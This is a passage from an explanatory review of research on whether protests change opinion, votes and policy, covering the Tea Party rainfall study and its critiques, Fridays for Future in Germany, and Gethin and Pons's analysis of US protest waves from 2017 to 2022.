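The book studies campaigns chosen because they had succeeded, so it can show how well-organized groups won but not how often such groups lose. A group with the same habits might still fail because the state legislature was hostile.

A movement can also have many organizations but do little organizing. Andrews, in *How Protest Works*, points out that the environmental movement has hundreds of groups and ample money but too little participation for the problems it faces. He attributes this to professional advocacy groups that contact supporters mainly to ask for donations. The Townsend clubs of the 1930s, whose members met locally, were closer to Han's idea of organizing.

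### Crowds that form online

Organizers once needed chapters, telephone trees and committees to assemble a large crowd. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that online tools have removed this requirement and, with it, a way for movements to practice making decisions together. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington got that practice over months of arranging buses, food, sound equipment and speakers. A movement that fills a square within days through social media has had no such practice. When the government changes its position, the crowd may have no accepted way to choose negotiators, change tactics or accept an offer, a problem Tufekci calls a "tactical freeze."

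Tufekci's main example is the 2013 occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul, which began as a protest against the park's redevelopment. When the government agreed to talk, the protesters had no recognized leaders who could settle on terms, and police soon cleared the park. Her argument also supports Chenoweth's doubts about crowds gathered by publicity alone, since a march of 200,000 may now show only that a message spread quickly.

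Online attention may not even lead people to sign a petition. Khalili (2026), in *It's time for movements to rethink social media*, describes a video he made to promote a petition against a German politician's appointment as president of the UN General Assembly. At least a million people watched it, but the petition, which had 49,000 signatures two months earlier, barely grew, and she got the job. One video is weak evidence, and Khalili acknowledges that his pitch or the petition itself may have been at fault.

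The French yellow vests are a strong counterexample. They organized through Facebook groups, had no recognized leaders and began blocking roads on November 17, 2018, over a planned rise in fuel taxes. In early December the government canceled the increase, and days later President Macron announced more money for low-paid workers. Their success also came from disruption, as Piven and Cloward would have expected. A movement that wants to stop something can win without negotiating, because the government only has to drop its plan. Their lack of structure mattered more afterwards. Activists who tried to act as spokespeople faced threats from other protesters, and lists linked to the movement won less than 1 percent of the vote in the 2019 European elections.

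### Police reform after Black Lives Matter

Most studies of movement organization lack a causal design, so selection bias is a common problem, including in research on American police reform. Brookings cites an analysis of more than 1,700 policing bills, which found that some states passed nearly 80 percent of their proposed police accountability bills and others less than 2 percent. Brookings argues that reform advanced where community groups kept lobbying between protests and stalled where mobilization was sporadic. But *The Politics of Police Reform in the States* found that party control predicted which states have adopted reforms since 2020. If states with strong community groups also tend to elect Democrats, Brookings's comparison may attribute to organizing an effect that is partly due to party control.

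*Defended or defunded?* found that the 2020 protests had no overall effect on police spending in the 300 largest American cities, although they did lead to state police reforms. In cities with large white populations, protest was counterproductive. According to Levine's *BLM protests and backlash*, the published version (Ebbinghaus, Bailey and Rubel, 2024) covers 264 cities and links this backlash to the slogan "defund the police."

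Even an adopted reform may change little. In *Does Protest Against Police Violence Matter?* (2021), the sociologist Susan Olzak studied American cities from 1980 to 2018. Cities with more protest against police brutality were more likely to set up civilian review boards, but Olzak found that the boards did not reduce deaths caused by police. The oversight office in Minneapolis suggests one reason. Half of its panelists were police officers, and according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The long battle for civilian oversight of the police*, only 39 of roughly 2,000 complaints from 2013 through 2019, the year before Floyd's murder there, led to formal discipline.

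The campaign 8 Can't Wait, which asks cities to adopt eight limits on police force, credits itself with legislative changes in 24 states and hundreds of cities, but acknowledges that getting departments to enforce them is a challenge. The Center for Policing Equity found no meaningful change in the national rate of nonfatal injuries caused by police between 2004 and 2021. Those data end only a year or so after the 2020 protests, too soon to judge the reforms that followed.

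Travis Campbell's study, summarized in the data archive ICPSR's *Evaluating how Black Lives Matter protests influenced police behavior* (2024), has one of the stronger designs. It used difference-in-differences to compare places with and without early Black Lives Matter protests in 2014 and 2015. Over the next five years, police killings fell by more than a tenth in the places with protests, relative to the others, and police there became more likely to adopt body cameras. Olzak also found fewer police killings of Black and Latino people where there was more protest. Public scrutiny may therefore change what officers do even when a formal reform does not. But both studies measured protest, so neither can show whether lasting local groups made the effect larger.

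### Who joins protests now

Local groups can train only the people they reach. In *Protest in Trump's America* (2026), the sociologist Dana Fisher reports on a spring 2026 survey of more than 23,000 Americans. Sixteen percent said they had taken part in a protest, and another 28 percent wanted to. In a 2018 poll, 12 percent said they had protested since Trump first took office. The 28 percent are a large pool of potential recruits, though wanting to protest is much easier than attending weekly meetings.

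Protesters at the largest marches against the second Trump administration, such as No Kings, tended to be highly educated, left-leaning, white and older. In the national survey, people aged 18 to 29 were the most likely to have protested in the past year. Fisher concludes that young people are protesting, but not at these marches. She suggests that pro-democracy groups could attract them by connecting the defense of democracy to deeper social and economic change, since young protesters care more about issues such as Gaza and racial justice. A broader list of demands might bring in more recruits, but it could also weaken the kind of unity that made Belgian politicians more willing to act.

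## The Tea Party rallies of 2009 and the school climate strikes of 2019

Zeynep Tufekci doubted that crowds which gather quickly have much lasting effect. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement, may be an exception. In February 2009 a television commentator, Rick Santelli, attacked the government's plan to refinance mortgages and called for a "Chicago Tea Party." Opponents of the bank rescue and the economic stimulus adopted the name, and on April 15, the day federal taxes are due, they held rallies in 542 counties. Estimates of total attendance range from 440,000 to 810,000. A year and a half later, Republicans won control of the House of Representatives.

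The rallies may have helped cause that victory, or they may only have shown a discontent that would have affected the vote anyway. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) tested this by comparing places where it rained on the rallies with places where it did not.

### Comparing wet counties with dry ones

The four economists used readings from about 12,000 weather stations and counted a county as wet if it got at least a tenth of an inch of rain on April 15, 2009. That gave them 588 wet counties and 2,170 dry ones. Simply comparing the two groups would mislead, because places where it often rains differ politically from places where it seldom does. So they used April weather from 1980 to 2008 to estimate how likely rain was in each county, and compared counties with about the same chance of it. If two counties each get rain on a quarter of April days and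 only one got rain on April 15, it is close to luck which one it was. They also adjusted for region, population, income, unemployment, racial composition and earlier votes.

Rain on Tax Day 2009 did not predict how counties had voted in 2008, which suggests that comparing rainy and dry counties is fair. On average, 0.161 percent of a county's population went to a rally. Rain reduced that by 0.082 percentage points, or about half, which means 82 fewer protesters in a county of 100,000 people.

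The wet and dry counties then drew apart.

| Outcome | Difference where it stayed dry | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population at the 2009 rallies | +0.082 points | 0.161% |
| Share of population listed online as Tea Party organizers, 2010 | +0.0077 points | 0.058% |
| Share of population at the 2010 Tax Day rallies | +0.065 points | 0.070% |
| Donations to one Tea Party fund, 2009–10, per resident | +0.14 cents | 1 cent |
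| Residents strongly supporting the Tea Party, October 2010 | +5.7 points | 12.0% |
| Share of population voting Republican for the House, 2010 | +1.04 points | 14.97% |
| Share of population voting Democratic for the House, 2010 | +0.14 points (not significant) | 12.76% |
| Republican share of the House vote, 2010 | +1.55 points | 52.5% |

Good weather for the 2009 rallies roughly doubled the size of local rallies in 2010. It also increased the Republican vote without reducing the Democratic vote, so the rallies seem to have worked mainly by mobilizing people. Newspapers in dry areas each ran about one more Tea Party article in the week of the 2009 rallies, an increase of 20 to 25 percent. The difference mostly disappeared afterwards and returned only around a few dates such as Tax Day 2010.

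Madestam and colleagues think that personal contact explains most of the rallies' effect. They cite interviews by Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson, who found that people who first met at rallies often went on to start local Tea Party groups. The rallies seem to have produced organizers, whereas in Mississippi the organizers came before the crowds. It helped, though, that the people who met at the rallies went on to hold regular meetings.

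### From one protester to twelve votes

The paper's best-known estimate is that each extra protester brought 12.59 Republican votes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 21. In the county of 100,000, rain kept 82 people away from the rally in 2009, and about 1,040 fewer residents voted Republican in November 2010. These rounded numbers give 12.7 votes per missing protester. Rain reduced attendance by 0.082 percent of the population and the Republican vote share by 1.55 points, so an extra 0.1 percent of the population at a rally raised that share by about 1.9 points.

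The rallies could add votes without each marcher persuading a dozen neighbors to vote, because some of the people who came became organizers, recruited others and knocked on doors for a year and a half. People who stayed home because of rain may also have been more moderate than the most committed supporters, as Madestam and colleagues suggest, and may have had more undecided friends.

Dividing 1.04 by the drop in attendance assumes that rain mattered only by shrinking the crowd. Rain can also keep reporters away and make a rally miserable for those who come, as the economists acknowledge. If 0.4 of the 1.04 points came about in those ways, the remaining 0.64 would amount to about 8 votes per protester. The result also depends on the crowd counts. Madestam and colleagues averaged three sources for their main estimate. When they instead used the highest count for each county, rain reduced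 attendance by 0.170 points, which implies about 6 votes per protester (1.04 divided by 0.170). An early draft that The American Prospect quoted put the effect at seven to fourteen votes.

The published paper estimates that the rallies added 3.2 to 5.8 million Republican votes nationally. Those totals do not match 12.59 votes per protester, which would give 5.5 million votes for 440,000 protesters and 10.2 million for 810,000. The published range implies about 7 votes per protester, which would still be a very large effect. Republicans won the national House vote in 2010 by about 6 million, and they would have expected to gain anyway because they were running against a new Democratic president's party with unemployment near 10 percent. It is hard to believe that one afternoon of rallies attended by fewer than 3 Americans in 1,000 supplied most of that margin. At the bottom of the confidence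 interval, 440,000 protesters would have added about 1.9 million votes, which is easier to accept.

### Votes and retirements in Congress

The rallies also seem to have affected members of Congress before the election. The American Conservative Union, a lobbying group, rates representatives from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. In 2010, representatives from dry districts scored 3 to 4 points higher than those from wet ones, or about one more conservative vote out of the 24 the group counted. The average Republican and the average Democrat were about 85 points apart. Many of the bills would have passed or failed anyway, so the effect on law was probably even smaller.

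Democratic incumbents in dry districts were also 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire before the election, while Republicans showed no such effect. But only about 12 of the 256 Democrats retired, fewer than 5 percent, so a few personal decisions could have produced the result or hidden it.

Madestam and colleagues used the voting records to test Lohmann's signaling model. In that model, a representative who knows that it rained should allow for the weather, just as the mayor in the chemical plant case subtracts the habitual protesters, so rain should not affect how she votes. Even if a washed-out rally left her poorly informed, letters and polls would inform her over the following months, and the voting difference between wet and dry districts would shrink. But the difference was, if anything, larger in 2010 than in 2009. They concluded that the rallies had changed opinion or built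 local pressure, and had not just revealed views that people already held. The evidence is suggestive, though 2010 was an election year, when representatives may be more attentive to everyone.

### The case against rain

Jonathan Mellon's objection applies to every study that uses weather this way. Anything researchers show weather affects, such as turnout, riots or economic growth, is another way rain might influence votes. In an early draft of his article, which the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed in *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), Mellon reviewed 185 studies and found 137 variables linked to weather. The published version lists 194 variables.

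Most of those routes are unlikely to matter for the Tea Party. Rain on April 15, 2009 may have put people in a bad mood or kept them from the shops, but neither effect would plausibly last until November 2010. Gaurav Sood, whose comments appear in Gelman's post, likewise considers short local changes in weather less suspect than droughts or shifts in climate. But rainy days often fall in rainy months. If a wet spring delayed planting and hurt incomes in some farm counties, it could have changed votes there even without a rally.

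Gelman added that if all the published effects of small events on behavior were as large as their discoverers believe, they would constantly interfere with one another. Some of the 194 links on Mellon's list are therefore probably much smaller than reported, or not real, which weakens the list as well as the studies it criticizes.

Some side effects of rain also weaken the finding more than others. If rain reduced news coverage of the rallies, the figure of 12.59 votes per protester is wrong, but a successful rally still helped Republicans. If rain hurt farmers, the whole finding is in doubt. In a related defense, Madestam and colleagues report the difference between wet and dry counties for every outcome, a comparison that does not assume rain worked only through crowd size.

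Sood also warned that researchers have no agreed way to measure rain, so they can try several measures and keep the one that predicts best. Most of Madestam and colleagues' results held when they raised the rainfall threshold or used the amount of rain instead of a wet or dry label. But when they counted only weather stations within ten miles of a district's center, the effects on survey opinions and on the 2009 voting records were no longer significant.

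The most damaging criticism of the Tea Party study, which also applied to the rainfall evidence on the 1968 riots, was that neighboring counties share rain, so there are far fewer independent cases than counties. *Randomization Inference with Rainfall Data* (Cooperman 2017) reexamined a well-known study of rain and turnout in presidential elections. It used real national rainfall patterns from 73 years to check how large an effect rain would seem to have when it had none. The estimates varied more by chance than the usual formulas had implied. Cooperman did not retest the Tea Party study, but Gelman made the same objection to it in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), writing that its true sample was closer to 5 or 10 than to 2,758.

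If the country had, hypothetically, eight weather regions and rain fell on two of them, there would be 28 possible pairs of rainy regions. The probability that rain fell by chance on the two regions with the smallest Republican gains would be 1 in 28, or 3.6 percent. So even a perfect match between rain and weak Republican results would barely pass the usual 5 percent test, however many counties each region contained.

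Madestam and colleagues had already run much the same check that Cooperman later proposed. They replaced the rainfall of Tax Day 2009 with the rainfall of 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008. These placebo dates had no Tea Party rallies, so any apparent effect of their rain is due to chance. The table gives the share of placebo dates with a larger effect than the real date.

| Outcome | Larger in the expected direction | Larger in either direction |
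|---|---|---|
| Attendance, 2009 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Local organizers | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Attendance, 2010 | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| Republican vote share, 2010 | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Conservative voting in Congress, 2010 | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| All outcomes combined | 0.0% | 2.9% |

The effects on attendance and organizers hold up well in the placebo test. The effect on the Republican vote share passes at the 5 percent level only if results in the expected direction alone are counted. That is defensible, because a conservative rally would be expected to raise the Republican vote, but the result is much less secure than a sample of 2,758 counties would suggest. The evidence is stronger for an average of several measures of Republican voting, for which only 1.2 percent of placebo dates produced a larger effect in either direction. None of the placebo dates comes from 2009, so the test could not detect anything peculiar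 to that spring, such as a wet month in farm country.

The Tea Party rallies probably strengthened local groups and won Republicans some votes, but the number of votes per protester is very uncertain. Gelman had doubts about the rainfall method but found it plausible that protests work by drawing potential activists into politics.

Rain has been a less reliable tool for studying other protests. *Weather to protest*, by Klein Teeselink and Melios, used it to study the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 and found that they raised the Democratic vote. But as *Do Protests Work?* points out, rain also appeared to affect the vote in six of nine placebo periods, including two weeks about a month before the protests began. Klein Teeselink and Melios suggested this was because rainy weeks tend to follow one another. For the Women's March of 2017, rain did not predict attendance, so researchers used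 an algorithm to select other weather measures that did.

### Earth Day 1970

The longest-running effects in this literature come from the first Earth Day, on April 22, 1970, when an estimated 20 million Americans took part in rallies, lessons and cleanups. *Do Protests Work?* describes a study by Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) that compared places where it rained that day with places where it did not. Rain on Earth Day was associated with weaker support for environmental protection in surveys from 1977 to 1993, and with more birth defects between 1980 and 1988.

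Many of the people these results describe were children on the first Earth Day in 1970. A woman who had a baby at 25 in 1985, for example, had been ten. If a day of lessons and marches shapes what children care about, a study that ended with the next election would miss most of its effect.

The proposed explanation for fewer birth defects is that Earth Day events increased local support for environmental protection, which reduced pollution and made babies healthier. The evidence that pollution fell is thin. Of the five pollutants that Hungerman and Moorthy tested, only carbon monoxide showed a clear change in the expected direction. With five tests at the 5 percent level, there is about a 23 percent chance that at least one will look significant by accident. If the air and water did not become much cleaner, it is unclear what protected the babies.

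The timing is harder to dismiss, because rain on April 22 predicted birth defects and attitudes while rain on the days around it did not. Hungerman and Moorthy also tried hundreds of placebo dates, as Madestam and colleagues had, and their results stayed about as strong as in the original analysis. A rival explanation would have to account for why rain did harm only on that day. The evidence that Earth Day changed attitudes is stronger than the evidence that it prevented birth defects.

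### School strikes and the German Greens

In 2019 students across the world skipped school, mostly on Fridays, to demand action on climate change. They were following Greta Thunberg, a Swedish teenager who had begun a strike outside her country's parliament. Most participants in the movement, Fridays for Future, were too young to vote, so they could affect elections only through other people. In Germany, the share of people who named the environment as one of the country's most pressing issues stayed around 4 percent from 2000 to 2018, then rose from about 10 percent to almost 60 during 2019.

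Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, asked whether the Greens gained more where more young people had marched. Reliable crowd counts did not exist, and many marchers came from outside the city where they protested. The researchers therefore combined a list of nearly 4,000 climate protests with mobile phone data on daily travel between German counties. If 400 more people than usual traveled from a rural county to Leipzig on the day of a march there, the method counted 400 protesters from that county. It could not distinguish marchers from shoppers, but comparing travel with the usual level excluded the normal number of Friday shoppers.

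The researchers then compared each county's Green vote in its latest European, federal or state election with the one before, a form of difference-in-differences. For each additional standard deviation of participation (a measure of how much counties typically differ), the Green share rose by 0.76 percentage points more, or about 5 percent of the party's average share of 15.4 percent. (The paper prints 0.5 percent, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) Counties with more protest had not been moving toward the Greens faster beforehand. Turnout barely changed, so the Greens seem to have taken voters from other large parties, whereas the Tea Party rallies had mostly brought out additional voters.

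Fabel and colleagues also used rainfall to estimate the effect of the first global strike, which an estimated 300,000 people in Germany joined on March 15, 2019. Controlling for the usual rainfall on that date and allowing for neighboring counties to influence one another, they found a gain of 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.85). The standard instrumental-variable calculation, applied to the same rainfall, gave 2.34 points (−0.15 to 4.83). They attribute the gap to the standard method's lower precision. But because two reasonable calculations from one day's weather differ by a factor of five, the rainfall evidence adds little to the comparison over time.

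The survey evidence on parents is stronger. In daily polls covering 76,563 people, local protest was linked to intending to vote Green only among parents whose children were of an age to join the strikes. If counties with many protests had been moving toward the Greens for other reasons, their childless residents would probably have shifted too. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they could not observe whether a particular parent's child had marched. It fits the idea that teenagers changed some of their parents' votes by arguing with them at home.

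For each standard deviation of extra protest in a constituency, its Green member of parliament was also 18 percent more likely to post about climate on Twitter, and local newspapers printed 9 percent more about it. Members from other parties responded much less. The strikes may therefore have helped the Greens partly by giving them more chances to talk about the issue on which voters already trusted them most.

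The Fridays for Future protests accounted for about 7 percent of the German Greens' gains in elections from 2019 to 2021, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future protests influenced parents, benefitted Green Party in German elections*. The party's vote share rose from 8.9 percent in the 2017 federal election to 14.8 percent in 2021. If the same proportion applied to that rise, the protests would explain about 0.4 percentage points of it. These estimates exclude any effect that was equal across counties, such as that of Thunberg's appearances on national television.

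The political scientist António Valentim studied the same movement. In *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes*, a seminar announcement from the Lisbon research institute ICS-Ulisboa, he draws on social psychology to argue that protests are effective when they expose voters to their message repeatedly. *CEF Literature Review April 2026*, from Climate Emergency Fund, an organization that finances climate activism, reports that local protests between 2018 and 2021 raised the Green vote share in the 2021 election by 2.16 percent, and that each additional protest added roughly 0.5 percent.

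Weekly strikes suit the argument about repeated exposure, since a shopkeeper on the route might have seen a dozen of them. But a town that holds a dozen strikes also has a group able to organize them, and its members may have been canvassing or running school projects in between. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of seeing repeated marches from the effect of having such a group in town. Fabel and colleagues cannot settle this because they added up participants over time, counting ten marches of 100 people the same as one march of 1,000.

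The German Greens entered the federal government in December 2021, but according to the Green European Journal, their electoral rise did not bring the rapid or bold climate policy that activists wanted. The journal also reports that disputes over other issues, most recently the war in Gaza, fragmented Fridays for Future.

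## Fourteen waves of American protest, 2017 to 2022

Most of the studies so far each examine one famous movement, and a movement may be famous partly because it worked. In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons tried to avoid this problem by studying every large wave of protest in the United States over about five years. They first issued the paper in April 2024 under a different title. Black Lives Matter, which dominates recent research on American protest, accounted for only about 23 percent of the protests in those years and 13 percent of the participants.

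### The list of protests

The list comes from the Crowd Counting Consortium, which Erica Chenoweth and the political scientist Jeremy Pressman started in 2017. Volunteers and paid research assistants collect the data from public sources, according to *Few-Shot Upsampling for Protest Size Detection* (2021). For each event they record the date, the city, the protesters' demands and, where they can find a figure, the size of the crowd. These figures usually come from the authorities or the organizers, who both have reasons to misstate them. *Image as Data* (2018) checks the recorded crowd sizes for the 2017 Women's March against counts of faces in photographs. On a logarithmic scale, the two sets of figures correlated at 0.76 across places, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

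Between January 20, 2017, and May 31, 2022, the consortium recorded about 110,000 events. Gethin and Pons sorted 92,000 of them into eight topics, such as racism, immigration and gun control. They plotted each topic month by month and called a large, sudden jump a wave, without giving a numerical cutoff for "large." Fourteen waves had matching survey data.

The table gives the number of protests and participants counted in the first two weeks of each wave. The last column shows which surveys tracked opinion on the protesters' issue. The daily survey is Nationscape, which interviewed nearly 500,000 Americans between July 2019 and January 2021, and the yearly survey is the Cooperative Election Study.

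| Wave | Start | Protests | Participants counted | Surveys of policy views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Women's March | January 2017 | 686 | 4,209,000 | Yearly |
| Against the "Muslim ban" on travel | January 2017 | 316 | 241,000 | Yearly |
| March for Science | April 2017 | 497 | 797,000 | Yearly |
| Second Women's March | January 2018 | 461 | 2,256,000 | Neither |
| March for Our Lives (gun control) | March 2018 | 5,395 | 3,203,000 | Yearly |
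| Families Belong Together (immigration) | June 2018 | 282 | 44,000 | Yearly |
| To protect the Mueller investigation | November 2018 | 898 | 33,000 | Neither |
| Lights for Liberty (immigration) | July 2019 | 756 | 116,000 | Yearly |
| Climate Strike | September 2019 | 1,420 | 430,000 | Both |
| To impeach Trump | December 2019 | 644 | 87,000 | Both |
| Against war with Iran | January 2020 | 485 | 12,000 | Yearly |
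| Third Women's March | January 2020 | 309 | 350,000 | Daily |
| After George Floyd's murder | May 2020 | 5,392 | 1,975,000 | Both |
| Fourth Women's March | October 2020 | 428 | 26,000 | Daily |

More than half of the events have no crowd figure, and Gethin and Pons counted those as zero, so the participant totals are minimums. The data also contain at least one mistake, listing the 282 Families Belong Together protests in 599 counties.

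### Two weeks of attention

Gethin and Pons compared the country before and after each wave began. They repeated this for the six waves that organizers had planned well ahead (the March for Science, the Climate Strike and the four Women's Marches). They also compared counties that had a protest with counties that had none, adjusting for 2016 vote and the shares of Black residents and college graduates.

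The table gives changes in tweets and searches in standard deviations and all other changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. For searches, the last column compares the media markets with the most protest to those with the least.

| Outcome | Nationwide, all waves | Nationwide, planned waves | Extra change where there was protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets on the issue | +0.88* | +0.57* | +0.26* |
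| Google searches on the issue | +1.66* | +0.67* | +0.10* |
| People giving any opinion on related policies | +0.7* | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Liberal answers on those policies | +0.8* | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| People intending to vote | −0.2 | −0.8* | −0.3 |
| People who would consider voting for Trump | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

Tweets jumped on the day a wave began and returned to their earlier level about ten days later. Searches took two to three weeks to subside. In Gallup's monthly surveys, the share of people who named the protesters' issue among the country's three most important problems rose by about 0.15 standard deviations in the first month, and the effect disappeared after three or four months. For the planned waves, the effect was about a third as large and disappeared after one month. The rise was no larger in counties with protests than in counties without them.

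The planned waves drew less attention than the others, and Gethin and Pons attributed this to their smaller size, about 600 protests each against 1,800. Searches for the word "protest" also rose less during them. But the planned waves involved more people, averaging about 1.3 million recorded participants in the table of waves against about 0.7 million for the others. The events that set off the other waves, such as a school shooting or a presidential order, may therefore explain more of the attention than the paper suggests.

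The protests changed policy views very little. Liberal answers rose 0.8 points, almost entirely because of the protests after Floyd's murder. Planned waves were followed by a small drop in intention to vote and a slight rise in approval of Trump, which might indicate backlash. The county comparison showed neither effect.

The retitled version adds official election results and the policies politicians proposed and adopted. Gethin and Pons again found that the waves generally had minimal effects. The Floyd protests were the only wave followed by a rise in legislative activity, which was on racial issues. They also increased support for the Democratic Party. Protest generally caused no political backlash unless it turned violent.

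### The protests after George Floyd's murder

In the weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed Floyd on May 25, 2020, the share of Americans giving liberal answers on racial issues rose by about 4 percentage points. The share who would consider voting for Trump fell by 2 to 3 points, and more people said they intended to vote. In the yearly survey, liberal views on race rose by 1 to 2 points more in counties with protests than elsewhere, but this difference disappeared once Gethin and Pons controlled for county characteristics.

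Reny and Newman agree that opinion shifted nationwide and that local protests had little effect on it. They also found that the shift came mostly from people who were already liberal or low in racial prejudice, while conservatives changed little or only briefly. The protests may therefore have widened a political divide even as the average American moved left.

By contrast, Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios found that Democrats gained 1.2 to 1.8 points more in counties with protests than in similar counties without them, according to King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact* (2025). If that estimate is right, "decisive" is defensible. A shift of 1.2 points from one candidate to the other changes the gap between them by 2.4 points, and Joe Biden carried Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin by less than 0.7 points each. Without those three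 states, he would have tied with Trump at 269 electoral votes.

The size of the estimate depends heavily on the method, however. The 2022 version of *Weather to protest* reports that the usual rainfall calculation overstated the effect about threefold, and instead uses one that allows for links between neighboring counties. The failed placebo tests described earlier further weaken the rainfall evidence, so the main support has to come from comparing counties over time. Gethin and Pons's county estimates for voting intentions are in the same direction but smaller and not always significant.

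The early conservative backlash that PsyPost describes had reversed by November, so a study that ended in the summer might have reported only the backlash. Klein Teeselink and Melios think the protests changed people's minds about racial inequality, not just brought existing supporters to the polls. Few Americans switch parties between presidential elections, so the protests could have changed only a small number of votes this way. Mutz (2022), in *Effects of changes in perceived discrimination during BLM*, studied people who switched between 2016 and 2020, and found that Americans as a whole came to perceive significantly more discrimination against Black people.

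At least one local shift in opinion outlasted the two weeks of online attention. Residents of Austin, Texas, can comment on the city's budget through an online exercise, and in 2020 their views on police funding changed far more than views changed in comparable exercises on the same platform. Gelauff and Goel (2023), in *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout*, found that a change in who responded could not explain the shift, which was still present in 2021. The gap between opposing opinions on police funding had also widened. However, people who fill in a budget questionnaire are not typical voters, and Austin is a liberal city.

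Congress did little to reform policing, which *The Politics of Police Reform in the States* attributes to partisan gridlock. Reform in states and cities depended heavily on which party governed and whether officials carried it out.

### Why this wave was different

Gethin and Pons reject size as the explanation, because the first two Women's Marches and the March for Our Lives drew larger crowds and had no such effect. Their count for the Floyd protests weakens this argument, because it covers only two weeks and treats every missing crowd figure as zero. It comes to just under 2 million, whereas Williams, Mezey and Singh (2021), in *#BLACKLIVESMATTER*, put participation in late May and June at 15 to 26 million. Those higher figures come from polls, and people overstate their own participation, but even a third of the lowest one would exceed the first Women's March. The Floyd protests also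 reached 1,381 counties, against 527 for that march, and went on for weeks.

The evidence that the larger marches failed is also weak. Neither survey of policy views covers the second Women's March. The other two large marches took place before the daily survey began, so it can't show how opinion changed from week to week around them. The only evidence on those two is the yearly survey's comparison between counties, which would miss a change that reached the whole country.

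Gethin and Pons raised press coverage as an explanation in the first version of their paper. It fits the national pattern, since people everywhere could watch the same reports. Coverage may also have affected legislators. Good Authority's *Will the Floyd protests lead to police reform?* describes pre-2020 research that found state legislators respond to widespread demonstrations and to the coverage that follows. Stories about police violence and poverty seemed to help reform more than pictures of burning buildings did. But reporters give more space to protests that are large or disruptive or that follow a shocking event, so the other explanations probably work partly through coverage.

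Floyd's killing might have changed opinion without the protests, since millions of people watched a bystander's video of it whether or not anyone marched near them. The best evidence that the protests added something comes from donations to online appeals for medical costs. *Can the Black Lives Matter Movement Reduce Racial Disparities?* (2023) concludes that the movement led people of other races to give more to disadvantaged groups, and that the rallies themselves contributed to this. A local rally had more effect when many others were taking place around the country, and the effect faded as the protests stopped. However, rallies may influence donations more easily than votes.

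In the retitled version, Gethin and Pons favor an explanation based on the form of the protests. They suggest that "transgressive contention," meaning protest that breaks the usual rules, has more impact than contained demonstrations such as permitted marches. The Floyd protests included unpermitted marches, blocked highways, clashes with police and some rioting, while the Women's Marches were orderly. Klein Teeselink and Melios treat the Floyd protests as evidence for peaceful mass mobilization. Both descriptions are accurate, because most of the events were peaceful and a minority were not. For Gethin and Pons's explanation to hold, confrontation must also have helped without causing the loss of white votes that Wasow found after the riots of the 1960s.

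The Floyd protests were the one exception among the fourteen waves, and one case cannot show why. They were unusually widespread, long, confrontational and heavily covered, they followed a filmed killing, and they took place in an election year during a pandemic. Any of these features, or a combination of them, could account for the difference. To separate their effects, researchers would need several waves that shared some of the features and lacked others. The protests against the travel ban and against family separation, for example, also followed shocking events and drew more attention than the planned marches did, but they didn't shift policy views in the same way.

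### The Women's March and the 2018 midterms

By the consortium's count, more than 4 million people joined the Women's March on January 21, 2017, the day after Trump's inauguration. The main march was in Washington, with over 600 "sister marches" elsewhere. A wave of progressive organizing followed, and Democrats won the House of Representatives in November 2018. In *Did the Women's March Work?*, Pinckney (2019) asks whether the marches caused any of this or only reflected opinions that would have led to the same result without them.

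Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, compared places where the weather on the day encouraged people to march with places where it did not. They found that larger marches increased turnout in the 2018 House election and made voters more likely to support women and candidates from ethnic minorities.

This method has the usual problem that neighboring places share weather, and a second problem because an algorithm chooses the weather measures. With enough measures to choose from, some will match attendance by chance. An instrument based on chance matches does not remove selection bias, so the estimate again compares places with big marches to places with small ones, which already differed politically. The seriousness of this second problem depends on how strict the algorithm was.

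The result need not contradict Gethin and Pons, who found no change in policy views in the counties that had marches in 2017, even three years later. Larreboure and González studied who voted and for whom. A march could bring sympathetic people to the polls 21 months later without changing anyone's mind about equal pay, much as the Tea Party rallies seem to have raised the Republican vote without lowering the Democratic one.

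In *The Impact of the 2017 Women's March on Female Political Representation*, Moresi used distance from the nearest march to study candidates instead of voters. More conservative women ran in Republican primaries closer to the marches, but this did not lead to victories. Democratic women ran and won in greater numbers whether or not there had been a march nearby.

The Democratic result has two possible explanations. The marches may have encouraged women to run across the country, including those who saw them only on television, in which case distance would not matter. Or Trump's election may have prompted both the marches and the candidacies. A comparison based on distance can't distinguish between them, but it does suggest that the marches' local effects were not the main reason more Democratic women entered Congress in 2019.

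### What the null results can rule out

Gethin and Pons call most of their estimates "precise null effects," meaning that the data rule out all but small changes. In counties with protests, they can rule out an average change in policy views of more than 1 point. This is strong evidence against the idea that an ordinary march changes the views of people who live nearby, but the results are less conclusive about elections. Their estimate for willingness to vote for Trump is a rise of 0.1 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.7 to a rise of about 0.9. A fall of 0.7 points would exceed Biden's margin in any of his three closest states.

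An effect that spread evenly through national news would show up only in the comparison before and after a wave, not in the comparison between counties. For the planned waves, the before-and-after comparison limits any rise in liberal views within six weeks to about 0.2 points. But the daily survey covers only three planned waves, the Climate Strike and the last two Women's Marches, and none drew even half a million counted participants. The calculation also treats the hundreds of thousands of interviews as the main source of uncertainty, although everyone in the country lived through the same news that month. The fourth Women's March, for example, took place 17 days before a presidential election. Three waves give only three before-and-after comparisons, so the margin of error should be wider than the published one.

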